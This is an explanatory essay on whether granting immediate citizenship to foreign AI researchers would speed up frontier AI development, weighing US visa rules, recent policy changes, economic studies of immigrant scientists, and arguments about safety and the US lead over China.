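# Would immediate citizenship for foreign AI researchers speed up frontier AI development?

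## What the policy would change, and what counts as faster

Under a hypothetical policy of immediate citizenship, a country, in most discussions the United States, would make foreign AI researchers citizens with full work rights at once. Today they spend years on temporary visas and then more years as permanent residents first. The open question is how much the policy would speed up the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and are known as frontier labs. People who want the United States to stay ahead of China hope for a large effect, while those who think AI already moves too fast for anyone to make it safe have reason to fear one.

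Immigrants founded 60 percent of the top AI startups in the United States, according to *Aligning High-Skilled Immigration Policy with National Strategy* (Neufeld, 2025), so it is at least plausible that visas affect the pace of AI development. No study measures that effect directly. The evidence comes from related cases, such as visa lotteries and quota changes. To apply it to immediate citizenship, we need to know what citizenship would change for a researcher and whose progress would count as faster.

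### From student visa to citizenship

Most foreign researchers first come to the United States to study. They study on an F-1 visa, and after graduation about half of foreign students take up optional practical training (OPT), which lets them work for one year, or three if their degree is in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). Nearly all foreign postdoctoral researchers hold a J-1 exchange visitor visa instead, and some J-1 holders must go home for two years before they can get another visa.

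The usual next step is the H-1B, a work visa for which an employer petitions on behalf of a named person. It lasts three years, and the employer can renew it once. After that, workers can extend their stay a year at a time if they have an approved green card petition and are waiting in the queue. Private employers share 85,000 new H-1Bs a year, 20,000 of them reserved for people with an advanced degree from a US institution. Neufeld reports that employers registered more than 358,000 candidates for those places in the spring of 2025. Universities and nonprofit or government research institutes are exempt from the limit. A university can therefore sponsor a foreign machine-learning researcher at any time, while a frontier lab that wants to hire the same person on a first H-1B must win one of the limited places.

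Strong researchers can get around this with the O-1A, a visa for people of "extraordinary ability". It has no annual limit, and the government issues about 10,000 a year. Each lasts three years and can be renewed, but an employer or other sponsor still has to file. The requirements resemble those for the EB-1A, the top category of green card. *Winning the Global Race for Artificial Intelligence Expertise* (Rand and Milliken, 2021) lists the EB-1A requirements as either a major international award or at least three of eight kinds of achievement, including prizes, scholarly articles, judging the work of others, and a high salary. Someone with well-cited papers and a lab's pay can often meet three, but an excellent engineer whose work inside a company is unpublished may struggle. A national commission on AI criticised the O-1 for this reason, saying its tests suit academics better than people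 in industry.

Permanent residence, the green card, comes next. For most workers, the employer must first get a labour certification, which means advertising the job and showing that the hire will not harm US workers. Rand and Milliken put the delay at several months to almost a year. EB-1A applicants and people who get a national interest waiver in the EB-2 category skip this step and need no employer. The EB-2 is the category below the EB-1 and is for people with advanced degrees or exceptional ability.

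Foreign researchers may also have to wait for a green card because the law limits how many are issued each year. At least 140,000 employment-based green cards are available annually worldwide, according to the State Department's *Visa Bulletin July 2026* (2026). Spouses and children count against that total, so only about 60,000 go to workers chosen for their skills or jobs. A second limit applies by country. Natives of any one country may receive no more than 7 percent of the combined family-preference and employment-based total, or about 25,600 green cards. This limit is generally based on country of birth, so a researcher born in Hyderabad who now holds a British passport waits in the queue for India.

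The EB-2 category shows how tight these limits are. It gets 28.6 percent of the employment-based total, or 40,040 green cards, according to the State Department's *India Per-Country Limit Reached in the EB-2 Category* (2026). India's seven percent share is about 2,800, including family members, plus whatever other countries leave unused. The June 2026 bulletin reached Indian applicants who had joined the EB-2 queue before 1 September 2013, as Business Today's *US July 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026) reported, and by then the government had already used up India's allotment for the rest of the fiscal year. Across all countries, more than a million people with approved petitions are waiting. Neufeld puts the expected EB-2 wait for Indians at over 100 years. Chinese applicants face the next longest waits, and even the EB-1 categories now have backlogs for both countries.

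For most other nationalities the EB-2 wait is closer to a year, so immediate citizenship would save a French researcher much less time than an Indian one, who would otherwise wait for most of a career.

Citizenship itself has no comparable queue. A permanent resident can apply after five years, or after three if married to a citizen. In practice, those who naturalised in fiscal 2023 had been permanent residents for a median of seven years, according to Newsweek's *US Gives 100,000 Migrants Citizenship*. The application accounts for little of that time, since median processing took 5.7 months in late fiscal 2025, according to Immi-USA's *USCIS Denial Rates and Processing Times in FY 2025*.

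### Three things in one grant

Immediate citizenship would give a researcher the right to enter the country and work there, the freedom to change employers, and the status of a citizen, and these matter to different people.

The right to enter and work in the US matters to researchers abroad whom a US lab wants to hire but can't, and to graduates whose OPT is about to run out. Researchers with an H-1B or O-1A already have this right temporarily.

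Freedom to change employers matters to people already in the country. An H-1B holder may move to another company, but according to Neufeld, the new employer must file fresh paperwork, pay the fees again, and go through labour certification as if the worker had just arrived. Starting a company is harder still, because the visa requires its holder to be an employee without sole decision-making power. A worker who loses a job has 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave.

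Citizenship adds a vote, a passport, and a right to live in the country that does not lapse after a long stay abroad. It also makes people eligible for most work that needs a security clearance, which the government generally restricts to citizens. Neufeld reports that 85 percent of the high-skilled immigrants on projects funded by the Department of Defense have naturalised. Citizenship would matter a lot for classified AI work, but most frontier model development is commercial and needs no clearance.

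Permanent residence already provides the first two, with no time limit and no sponsor. It also takes a person out of the class of "foreign persons" in US export-control law (roughly, anyone who is not a citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee), a class that matters for the export-control order of June 2026. An immediate green card would therefore do nearly everything for the pace of AI development that immediate citizenship would do, so it makes sense to treat the two together as secure status. Citizenship might even do less in one respect, because India and China, the countries with the longest queues, do not allow dual citizenship. Some of the people with most to gain would have to give up their old nationality to become US citizens, which a green card does not require.

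### Proposals and precedents

US law has no general route for foreign researchers to become citizens on arrival, and the proposals that have made progress would grant only permanent residence.

The best-known proposal would give foreign students a green card when they graduate. Donald Trump backed a broad version in June 2024, as a candidate, when he said on a podcast that foreign graduates of US colleges should get one automatically. His campaign almost immediately narrowed this to the most skilled graduates, after vetting. Neufeld is sympathetic to the idea but thinks the broad version is a mistake, because it would reward colleges for selling degrees mainly as a way to immigrate, a problem that Britain and Canada both ran into. He would accept it for STEM doctorates, which are hard enough to obtain that few people would do one just to immigrate.

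A narrower proposal would exempt only certain people from the annual green card limits. The House of Representatives passed an exemption for people with STEM doctorates in February 2022 as part of the America COMPETES Act, but Congress dropped it from the final law, the CHIPS and Science Act. Neufeld would also exempt EB-1A applicants and anyone with a job offer above a salary threshold, for which he suggests $200,000. Frontier labs pay enough that the salary exemption would probably cover almost every researcher they wanted to hire. Abolishing the country limits without adding green cards would help much less than it seems. According to a Congressional Research Service projection that Neufeld cites, it would lengthen the expected 2030 EB-2 wait for most countries from one year to 37.

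Three older laws come closer to selecting individuals in the national interest. Only one of them, section 316(f) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, concerns citizenship. It waives the normal five years of residence for people who have made an extraordinary contribution to national security or to US intelligence work. They must still have lived in the country for a year and otherwise qualify, and the government may naturalise no more than five people a year this way. Because the provision rewards a contribution already made, a lab could hardly use it to recruit.

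Public Law 110, the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949, lets the head of the agency, together with the Attorney General and the immigration authorities, admit people who would ordinarily be refused if their admission serves national security or the intelligence mission. But it grants permanent residence, not citizenship, and is limited to 100 people a year, including family members.

The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992 resembles the AI proposal most in its purpose. After the Soviet Union broke up, Congress wanted to bring its weapons scientists to the United States and keep them from working for other governments. The act offered green cards to as many as 750 scientists and engineers, not counting their families, with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other advanced fields, and it didn't require them to have a job offer. Congress renewed the program in 2002 with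 a limit of 950, and it has since expired. When the Biden administration asked for something similar for Russian scientists in 2022, Congress did not act.

All three show that Congress will make exceptions for technical talent, and how large those exceptions are. For comparison, the government approved 219 H-1B beneficiaries for Anthropic alone between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, according to *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026). An offer to AI researchers in general would need a new law.

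### The rules in December 2026

Since September 2025 the US government has been tightening immigration policy, though courts have blocked much of what it tried. This affects the estimate because the effect of granting citizenship is the difference from what would have happened without it, and that baseline keeps changing.

In September 2025, President Trump issued a proclamation requiring a $100,000 payment for each new H-1B petition for someone abroad without a valid H-1B visa. On 8 June 2026, Leo Sorokin, a federal judge in Massachusetts, struck down the charge as a tax that Congress had never authorised, and the appeals court in Boston refused to suspend his ruling (Hindustan Times, *US court rejects Trump administration bid to revive $100,000 H-1B visa fee*, 2026). A judge in Washington had already upheld the charge in a separate challenge by a business group, and that case was also on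 appeal in August (Arizona Daily Star, *Trump administration moves to impose more than $100,000 fee*, 2026).

Trump extended the requirement anyway on 18 September, for another year. By then more than 700 petitions had included the payment, according to Caldwell's *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee requirement for another year* (2026). Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee* (2026) suggested that the government might start collecting again on the basis of the new proclamation. But on 4 December, Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm's *FY 2028 H-1B Cap Season* (2026) described the payment as blocked and unenforceable while the appeal continues.

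Meanwhile, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has proposed a replacement. Its *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), published on 25 August, would charge $103,265 for every petition that falls under the annual limit. The fee would apply to petitions for people the blocked charge did not cover, especially foreign students already in the country who want to move from OPT to an H-1B. Universities and nonprofit research organisations would not pay, and an employer hiring someone who already holds an H-1B under the limit ordinarily would not either, as National Law Review's *DHS Proposes $103,265 Fee for Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions* (2026) explains. The comment period closed in September, and the fee was still a proposal on 4 December.

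One change that did take effect probably helps frontier labs. In December 2025, DHS finalised a rule that weights the H-1B lottery by wage level. A candidate at the highest of four levels gets four entries and a candidate at the lowest gets one, so labs that pay well gain at the expense of employers that do not. Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes as rule advances* (2026) reports that a second rule, which would raise the minimum wages for H-1B and green card sponsorship, had reached final White House review by early November. That rule seems unlikely to affect frontier labs much.

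The May 2026 change on green cards is a memorandum to immigration officers, though people often call it a rule. Applicants who already live in the United States can normally become permanent residents without leaving, a step known as adjustment of status. Three quarters of the people who got employment-based green cards in 2023 did so this way. USCIS, the agency that handles these applications, told its officers in *Adjustment of Status is a Matter of Discretion and Administrative Grace* (2026), dated 21 May, to treat adjustment as "extraordinary" relief from the normal process, which runs through a US consulate abroad. A spokesman then announced that temporary visa holders "must return to their home country to apply", except in extraordinary circumstances (quoted in full in Samson, 2026, *Trump admin walks back green card memo as Asian backlogs loom*).

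About a week later DHS retreated, calling the memo a reminder of the case-by-case discretion that officers had always had, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS issues policy memorandum characterizing adjustment of status* (2026). H-1B holders have some further protection because their visa is "dual intent", which means they may lawfully plan to settle while on temporary status. The memo acknowledges this, but a footnote states that holding such a visa is not enough on its own for approval. Some lawyers said that officers had begun asking applicants why they had not applied from home. A group of plaintiffs led by the American Association of University Professors sued on 5 October, and by mid-November the tracking project listed no ruling. Researchers whom officers do send abroad face delays, since Pabian Law (2026) reported in the autumn that green card interviews at consulates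 were running late around the world.

Foreign students have done better in court. On 16 November a federal judge struck down a rule that would have replaced their open-ended stays with fixed terms, generally of up to four years, according to Republic World's *US Judge Strikes Down Trump Administration Rule Restricting Stays for Foreign Students* (2026). Higher Ed Dive's *Court blocks DHS policy limiting international student training opportunities* reports that another judge temporarily blocked limits on internships during a degree.

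Other measures are still unresolved. Rahman reports a proposal to abolish the 60-day grace period after a job loss, and the suspension of Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from the labour certification programme. Anthropic, which has fought the administration over military uses of its models, warned investors of "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". If half of these measures survive in court, secure status will matter much more to foreign researchers than it did in 2024, so granting them immediate citizenship would change more.

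### Faster for whom

"Faster" could mean at least three things: the best model anywhere improves more quickly, one country's labs get further ahead of labs elsewhere, or a single lab progresses more quickly.

Leila, a hypothetical researcher, works on training methods in the London office of an American frontier lab. Most of her team is in San Francisco, but she has not been with the company long enough for a transfer visa, so she joins meetings by video in the evening. The United States then grants her citizenship, and she moves to San Francisco, staying with the same company and project. Suppose she produced 100 units of useful research a year in London, working in person with her team raises this to 105, and the whole lab produces 20,000.

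Her lab gains five units, or 0.025 percent. It had the other hundred already.

The worldwide frontier gains at most the same five units, and possibly none. It advances by that small amount if her lab has the best model and nobody else was about to find what she finds. If her lab is in third place, her extra work helps it catch up with the leader but doesn't make the world's best model arrive any sooner.

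How much the United States gains depends on how research is counted. If it is counted by where people work, the United States gains 105 units and Britain loses 100. Leila was already working for the American side, however, so counting by who owns the models shows the American lead over Chinese labs growing by only five units. Much of the research on skilled immigration counts patents, papers or companies in the receiving country. That method would include all 105 units, and treating the result as a gain to the frontier would overstate the gain by a factor of 21.

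Leila's previous job matters as much as her new one. If she had come from a frontier lab in Beijing, the American lead would have grown by 205 units, because the United States would have gained 105 and China would have lost 100, while the world's total would have risen by only five. If she had come from a London bank, where she wrote trading software and did no AI research, the world's total would have risen by all 105. In each case, Leila is a marginal researcher, someone whose place or kind of work changes because of the policy, but she adds a whole researcher to the field only if she comes from the bank.

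How soon the most capable models arrive depends on progress at the worldwide frontier. The natural measure is the speed-up, the percentage by which that progress would be faster with the policy than without it. A 1 percent speed-up sustained for a year would bring that year's progress forward by about three and a half days.

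## The case that it would speed up frontier AI

Few of the people who want easier immigration for AI researchers have tried to estimate a speed-up. They mostly write about keeping the United States ahead, and take it for granted that more researchers there would mean better AI sooner. Their arguments fit together into a chain of five claims:

1. Researchers who can improve frontier models are scarce.
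2. Many of them are foreign.
3. Immigration rules keep some of them out of the United States, or in jobs where they contribute less.
4. Frontier labs would put them to work at once.
5. More research labour, meaning the work of designing and running AI research, brings faster progress.

If any of these claims is false, citizenship would do little to speed up frontier AI. Most of the argument appears in *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, the Washington think tank where Neufeld works. Kraus (2025) makes it most fully in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, an essay for the national security publication Lawfare. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and new technology, made much the same case in an opinion piece around 2019.

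### From scarce talent to faster progress

The Institute for Progress cites pay and employment as evidence that researchers are scarce. Between 2015 and 2019, the number of computer research scientists employed in the United States grew by 73 percent, and their average wages grew by 27 percent, four times as fast as wages nationally. The rapid rise in wages suggests that employers wanted more researchers than they could find, whereas the growth in employment alone could have meant only that more people had trained for the work.

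Those figures are old, and they cover everyone with the job title. For the current market, Kraus points to pay packages of more than $100 million, and to one reported offer from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg that could have been worth over $1 billion across six years. Companies evidently think a few people are worth that much. These offers are weaker evidence of what the two-thousandth best researcher is worth, and a visa policy is much more likely to add someone at that level.

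Many top AI researchers are foreign. Kraus cites an estimate that about 72 percent of elite AI researchers took their first degree outside the United States, and that about a third come from India or China. Six of the eight people who introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, were immigrants or foreign by birth. But the 72 percent includes people who already have secure status in the United States and others who may not want to move there.

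Immigration rules could keep some of this talent out of frontier labs. Some people leave the country. In a CSET survey of people with AI doctorates, a third of those who had left the United States said that immigration constraints were highly relevant to their decision. Others stay but may take a university post when they would rather work at a frontier lab, because universities are exempt from the H-1B limit. The Institute for Progress calls these people "locked in academia" and cites research finding that more science graduates settle for academic jobs as green card queues grow. Secure status could let these researchers, who are already in the country, move to frontier labs.

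Visa problems also take up the time of people who already have the right job. CSET quotes the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow, who called restrictions on foreign collaborators "one of the largest bottlenecks to our collective research productivity". In a 2021 survey that Kraus cites, 69 percent of AI researchers in the United States said that visa and immigration problems seriously hindered high-quality research. Neither source estimates how much work is lost.

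Most foreign graduates stay, however. The Institute for Progress reports that 87 percent of international students who finished computer science doctorates in 2017 intended to stay, and data from the Carnegie Endowment suggest that most leading Chinese-born researchers already in the country remain. Fewer researchers may be arriving. In *How anti-immigration policy could cost the US its AI leadership*, Costa Oliveira quotes a Stanford AI Index 2026 finding that the number of AI researchers and programmers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017. But he also blames the cost of living and a saturated market, which citizenship would not fix.

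CSET's researchers had no doubt that employers would use the extra people, since AI companies were already hiring every qualified candidate they could find. For the same reason, they thought immigrants were unlikely to crowd out other people the companies would otherwise have hired.

The last claim, that more researchers mean faster progress, gets the least support from its advocates. An editor's note to O'Brien (2026), in *Closing America's Front Door*, expresses "great certainty" about the impact of skilled immigrants on research and innovation. That certainty rests on research about innovation in general, but a chemist or an ordinary software engineer needs far less computing power than someone testing ways to train a frontier model. Kraus gives a closer example, DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built a strong model with relatively little computing power, arguably because its researchers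 were so good. If so, good researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. But DeepSeek's researchers did this in China, so the example also shows that researchers can contribute a lot to AI without moving to America.

In *High-Skilled Immigration and International Students Are Good For the U.S.*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2025) responds to the objection that talented people would contribute as much to global AI if they worked elsewhere. He argues that they make more progress in Silicon Valley, Boston and a few other American hubs, where they can find each other and collaborate, and that new hubs elsewhere would take time to catch up. In the hypothetical example, the five units that Leila gained by joining her team in San Francisco represent this benefit. Ng doesn't estimate its actual size, but the case for a worldwide speed-up depends heavily on it, because many of the researchers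 who would move already do AI research elsewhere.

### Founders, jobs and visa applications

Advocates most often cite the number of AI companies founded by immigrants. The Institute for Progress's *Most of America's Top AI Companies Were Founded by Immigrants* (2025) found that 25 of the 42 US-based companies on the 2025 Forbes "AI 50", a list of promising startups, had at least one immigrant founder. These included OpenAI and Anthropic. India and China supplied the most founders, with nine and eight. Earlier counts for the 2019 and 2023 lists put the share of companies with an immigrant founder at about two thirds.

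Kraus compares this with immigrants' share of the US population, about 14 percent, but that exaggerates the contrast because a company counts if it has just one immigrant founder. If every company had three founders, and each founder had a one in four chance of being an immigrant, 58 percent of the companies would count. Founders of AI companies also come mostly from technical jobs. Kraus reports that about 70 percent of Silicon Valley's college-educated tech workers come from abroad, and compared with that group, immigrants hardly look overrepresented among founders.

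The count is also better evidence about student visas than about citizenship for researchers. CSET estimates that 72 percent of the immigrant founders on the 2019 list first came to the United States as students. Ng came as a teenager and describes himself at that age as relatively unskilled and clueless. No programme for AI researchers would have selected him. The route into top companies still starts early. Fry and Glennon (2025) found in *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent* that immigrant graduates commonly enter top AI firms through internships, which they are more likely to get if their academic advisers have ties to industry. An offer of citizenship on graduation might attract more students, but they would reach the labs years later.

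In *Immigration and Regional Specialization in AI*, the economist Gordon Hanson (2021) asked whether US regions that received more college-educated immigrants between 2000 and 2018 came to specialise more in AI work.

The census does not count AI workers separately, so Hanson searched its list of job titles for ones that combine a word such as "computer", "data" or "software" with one such as "design", "research" or "scientist". He found 30 such titles in five occupations, and 16 of the titles were new since 1990. Employment figures exist only for whole occupations, so he multiplied each occupation's working hours by the share of its titles that were both new and related to AI. By this measure, foreign-born workers accounted for 54.6 percent of the growth in AI-related work.

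Simply comparing places would have been misleading, because a city with growing AI companies attracts immigrants. Hanson therefore predicted how many would arrive in each place from things that its own AI companies were unlikely to have influenced, a method that economists call a shift-share design. For Indian immigrants to Austin, he combined three numbers:

- how much the number of Indian graduates working in the rest of the United States had grown;
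- what share of Indian graduates already worked in Austin in 2000, leaving out those in AI-related jobs;
- how common AI-related jobs were among Indian graduates elsewhere in the country.

He multiplied these together to predict arrivals from India, relative to the size of Austin's graduate workforce, then added up the results for all countries of origin.

Hanson did this for 722 commuting zones, areas in which most people both live and work. Among men, AI-related work grew about one standard deviation more in a zone at the 75th percentile of predicted immigration than in one at the 25th, a large difference for such studies. All of the extra work went to foreign-born men, and the effect on US-born men was close to zero. The pattern for women was similar but weaker.

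This seems to support CSET on crowding out, though not very firmly. The estimate for US-born men is imprecise, and the uncertainty range Hanson reports includes a loss nearly half as large as the gain for foreign-born men. He also expects little crowding out in a single city because the city can sell its extra AI work to the rest of the world. A frontier lab with a fixed number of chips for experiments may be less able to expand.

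A larger problem with applying the study to frontier AI is that Hanson compared places with each other. He could tell whether AI employment grew more in Austin than in Tulsa, but not how much immigration added to it nationally, as he acknowledges. His job titles also include many ordinary software engineers, and his data end in 2018, before modern chatbots. Employment is also only an input to AI development, and a city could double its AI workforce without making the best model arrive any sooner.

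Even so, Hanson concluded that by controlling skilled immigration the US government "in effect regulates the pace of growth in AI". In a post, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, took this to mean that immigration restrictions deter AI development in the United States. The post quotes Hanson's April 2021 abstract, in which he wrote that access to skilled workers "constrains" the growth of AI jobs. By August he had changed this to "may constrain", which fits his evidence better.

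The frontier labs' own visa applications are more recent and more direct evidence. Business Today's *Why AI firms like Anthropic, OpenAi are filing for more H-1B visas* reports a Business Insider analysis that found Anthropic had 59 certified H-1B applications in the second quarter of fiscal 2026, up from 10 a year earlier. OpenAI's rose from 20 to 63, while Google's fell by 64 percent. Not all of these applications are for researchers or lead to a visa, since certification is an early step. Anthropic and OpenAI were also growing quickly, so they would probably have applied for more visas whatever the rules.

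They did this while the government was charging $100,000 for many new hires from abroad. A recruiter quoted by Business Today called the charge "a rounding error" compared with the cost of failing to hire the right researcher. That supports the claim that labs badly want these researchers, but it also suggests that labs will find a way to hire the best of them under almost any rules.

Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026 is weaker evidence than some of the coverage suggests. Rahman reports that the company warned of possible targeted visa actions and said that policies that "restrain the flow of professional and technical talent" could make it harder to recruit and keep staff. Companies list many possible dangers in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and this warning comes with no estimate of how many people Anthropic has failed to hire. It is therefore not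 a measure of the harm, as the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*, implies. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* adds that the filing does not establish that the government has begun any targeted visa actions, and that Anthropic's 219 H-1B approvals since fiscal 2021 are not a count of its current H-1B staff.

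### What the next researcher would add

Immigrants clearly do a large share of American AI work. That share describes people already in the country, so it does not show that more immigrants would speed up the work in proportion.

Suppose a frontier lab has 200 equally productive researchers, 120 of them foreign. If all 120 left, the lab would lose 60 percent of its output. Immediate citizenship would not add that 60 percent, because the lab already employs those people. If it let the lab hire ten more researchers who were as productive as their colleagues, output would rise by 5 percent. If the newcomers were half as productive, perhaps because the lab had already hired the strongest candidates or because they had to wait for computing power, output would rise by 2.5 percent. If the lab also hired five fewer Americans who were as productive as the newcomers, the gain would fall to 1.25 percent.

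The next researcher admitted could also be better than average. The H-1B lottery still depends partly on chance, so it turns away some people who are as good as those it lets in. Advocates can also argue that a few people matter enormously in AI and that nobody can identify them in advance. A country that turned away one future inventor of something like the Transformer would lose far more than an average researcher's output. This is a good reason to admit more people, but it makes the effect on the frontier harder to predict. Most groups of ten extra researchers will include nobody like that, and even if one does, someone elsewhere might have had the same idea a few months later.

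### Whether faster would be better

Some people accept that immigration speeds up AI and conclude that the United States should admit fewer AI researchers. They fear that AI will become dangerously powerful before anyone knows how to control it. Effective altruists, whose movement looks for the most effective ways to do good, have debated a proposal to slow AI through immigration policy. The broadest version would end high-skilled visa programmes. A narrower one would keep them but forbid visa holders to work on AI, so the country could still admit, for example, an Oxford-educated economist.

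The debate was partly about Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds both AI safety research and advocates of skilled immigration. It recommended $9.3 million over three years for the Institute for Progress (Open Philanthropy, *Institute for Progress General Support 2023*, 2023) and $1.1 million for a fund that supports wider use of O-1 and J-1 visas (Open Philanthropy, *Fund for Global Talent Mobility High-Skilled Immigration Grants November 2024*, 2024). If such grants make it much easier for frontier labs to hire, they work against the foundation's safety grants. The defence is that skilled immigrants go into every field, so the effect on frontier AI is probably small, and that AI safety benefits from immigration too.

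Safety researchers do need visas, and some have had to leave Berkeley, where much of the field works, because they could not get one. Visas are a problem in other countries too. In *Dragon God's Shortform*, an aspiring safety researcher in Britain calls immigration "such a tight constraint" and worries about losing years to a software engineering job taken for the visa. If restrictions slowed safety research and frontier development by the same percentage, dangerous models would arrive later, but researchers would have done no more safety work by then. Governments would still gain some time to pass laws, but restrictions would help safety research only if they slowed frontier development more than they slowed safety work.

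A ban on AI work would also be hard to enforce. Economists run regressions, a simple form of machine learning, every day, so a cautious visa officer might refuse the Oxford economist after all. Opponents also asked why a limit on AI work should apply only to immigrants. Rules for the labs would apply to everyone and might be no harder to pass.

Companies could also move the work abroad. Britta Glennon found that US multinationals did this when H-1B visas became harder to get. A frontier lab that cannot bring a researcher to San Francisco can often employ that person in London or Toronto. The lab then loses little from a refusal, as in Leila's case, and some of the work might also end up beyond the reach of American regulators.

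Supporters of a speed-up mostly want it to help maintain America's lead in AI. Kraus argues that this lead supports the country's economic and military strength, and that talented people will exist regardless of immigration law, so the only question is where they should live and work. The Institute for Progress wants the Defense Department to find and recruit valuable people at Chinese AI labs, following the model of Project Paperclip, which brought German scientists to America after the Second World War.

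In the 1950s the United States took away the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen's security clearance, held him under house arrest for five years and then sent him back to China, where he led the development of its ballistic missiles. *Strategic High Skill Immigration*, an essay on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, presents his case as a warning against driving foreign scientists away.

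The essay is meant to appeal to both camps. It argues that if talent gathers in one country, that country's lead grows, and its labs can spend more on safety because nobody is close behind. It adds that one government could regulate those labs more easily than several governments could agree on a treaty. The essay acknowledges that gathering talent might speed up dangerous technology, but argues that ideas about safety would spread faster too, and leaves open which effect would be larger. Its argument for safety also depends on American labs using their lead to be careful. They compete with each other as well as with China, so a larger lead over DeepSeek would do little to reduce the pressure on OpenAI from Anthropic.

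Espionage could undo some of the gain. Kraus accepts that a tiny fraction of Chinese researchers might steal trade secrets, but thinks better cybersecurity and vetting would deal with this more effectively than keeping Chinese researchers out. He adds that China is so close behind that it can gain only a limited amount by copying. That makes theft less worrying, but also suggests that the lead he wants to protect is small.

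How much the two camps disagree depends on where the new researchers come from. As the variations on Leila's case showed, someone who leaves a Beijing frontier lab for an American one adds far more to the American lead than to worldwide progress. People who want a larger lead should welcome that move, and people who want AI to slow down have little reason to object. The two camps do disagree about someone who leaves a London bank to start doing AI research, because that person adds equally to the lead and to worldwide progress. Citizenship for every foreign AI researcher would bring in some people of each kind, while a programme aimed at rival labs would mostly attract researchers of the first kind.

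Another idea for slowing AI development in China without speeding it up in the United States is for a third country, such as Canada, Switzerland or Singapore, to admit more Chinese scientists. These countries have smaller AI industries, so fewer of the scientists would end up doing frontier research. But some of them would otherwise have gone to the United States, so American labs would have fewer researchers.

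## The case that it would change little

Sceptics may doubt, for any of three reasons, that offering citizenship would add much to what frontier labs already get done, even if good AI researchers are scarce and many of them are foreign. The policy might mostly move people who would have done the same work elsewhere. New arrivals might take places that other able people would have filled. Or the main shortage at labs might be of chips, not people. Hardly anyone has made these arguments about citizenship for AI researchers in particular. They come from an essay on great-power rivalry, from economists who study immigrant scientists, and from AI executives explaining what holds their own companies back.

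### Moving researchers without adding any

Few people are good enough to improve a frontier model, and the labs already compete for them worldwide, employing them in foreign offices if necessary. On this view, a citizenship offer would mostly change where these people live, and the total amount of frontier research would stay about the same.

According to AI News, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that every lab wants the same small number of researchers. Meta hired from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that one member of Meta's superintelligence team, Ethan Knight, quit after less than a month and went back to OpenAI. Meta may gain a lot from hiring its rivals' researchers, but this adds no researchers to the field.

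*Strategic High Skill Immigration* applies this reasoning to countries. It treats talented people as a fixed resource that governments compete for, and argues that this competition is safer than a race to build weapons. Engineers may get more done in one country than in another, but moving them does not increase the total number of engineers.

Many foreign researchers are also in the United States already. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) reports that 83 percent of the Chinese students who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2017 and 2019 were still in the country in 2023. Citizenship could have kept at most the other 17 percent. But these figures cover all of science and engineering, predate the restrictions of the past year, and include people who stayed but are unable to leave academia. Unlike the sceptics,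 Simon thinks the United States keeps so many people because it has been open, and that broad restrictions would drive them away.

Suppose 100 researchers accept citizenship and move to American labs. Ninety of them already did frontier research abroad, and each gets 5 percent more done after the move, as Leila did. Together, they add as much work as 4.5 researchers abroad would do. The other ten come from jobs outside AI, so all their work is new. If they are as productive as the others are after the move, they add the work of 10.5 researchers abroad, which brings the worldwide gain to 15.

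The total depends heavily on the 5 percent figure. Someone who agrees with Andrew Ng about hubs might expect working in an American hub to raise output by 30 percent, in which case the same 100 people would add 40.

People who hold this view can still expect a large effect on one country's lead if the researchers leave a rival's labs, as in the Beijing version of Leila's case. The essay suggests that emigration from the former Soviet Union probably slowed risky technology there. China would be much harder to weaken this way. In *Can we actually "brain-drain" China?*, on Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith answers no, though he thinks skilled immigration would greatly boost the American economy. China now trains far more science and engineering students each year than the United States does, so American labs would have to attract the few people whom Chinese labs could not easily replace.

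### Competing for the same places

Even a researcher who is new to the field might add little if a lab has limited posts, experienced supervisors, and chips for experiments. The newcomer would take up resources that someone else might have used almost as well.

The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran make this argument about immigrant scientists in *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science* (2014). They accept that newcomers bring ideas that can help their colleagues, but add that "scientists must also compete for scarce resources such as jobs, journal space, and attention". Their evidence comes from the collapse of the Soviet Union, which sent more than 1,000 mathematicians abroad, about a third of whom settled in the United States.

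The Soviet government had kept its mathematicians isolated for decades, and they had specialised in different subjects from the Americans. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, count 1.4 Soviet papers on integral equations for every American one in the late 1980s, but only 0.06 in statistics. After 1992, an American who worked on integral equations therefore faced many new colleagues and competitors, while an American statistician faced very few. Borjas and Doran used this difference as a natural experiment.

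Americans in the most Soviet-like fields went on to publish 4,015 papers a year, fewer than the 5,062 expected from their earlier record. Those in the least Soviet-like fields published more than expected. Borjas and Doran put the total for all Americans and émigrés at 9,245 papers a year, including 371 by émigrés. That was slightly below the 9,482 they would have expected if the émigrés had never come.

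They attribute much of this to a lack of jobs. Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, full-time faculty in mathematics departments that award doctorates grew only from 6,008 to 6,147, and the leading 82 departments shrank. Some of the Americans moved to weaker universities, and others went to Wall Street.

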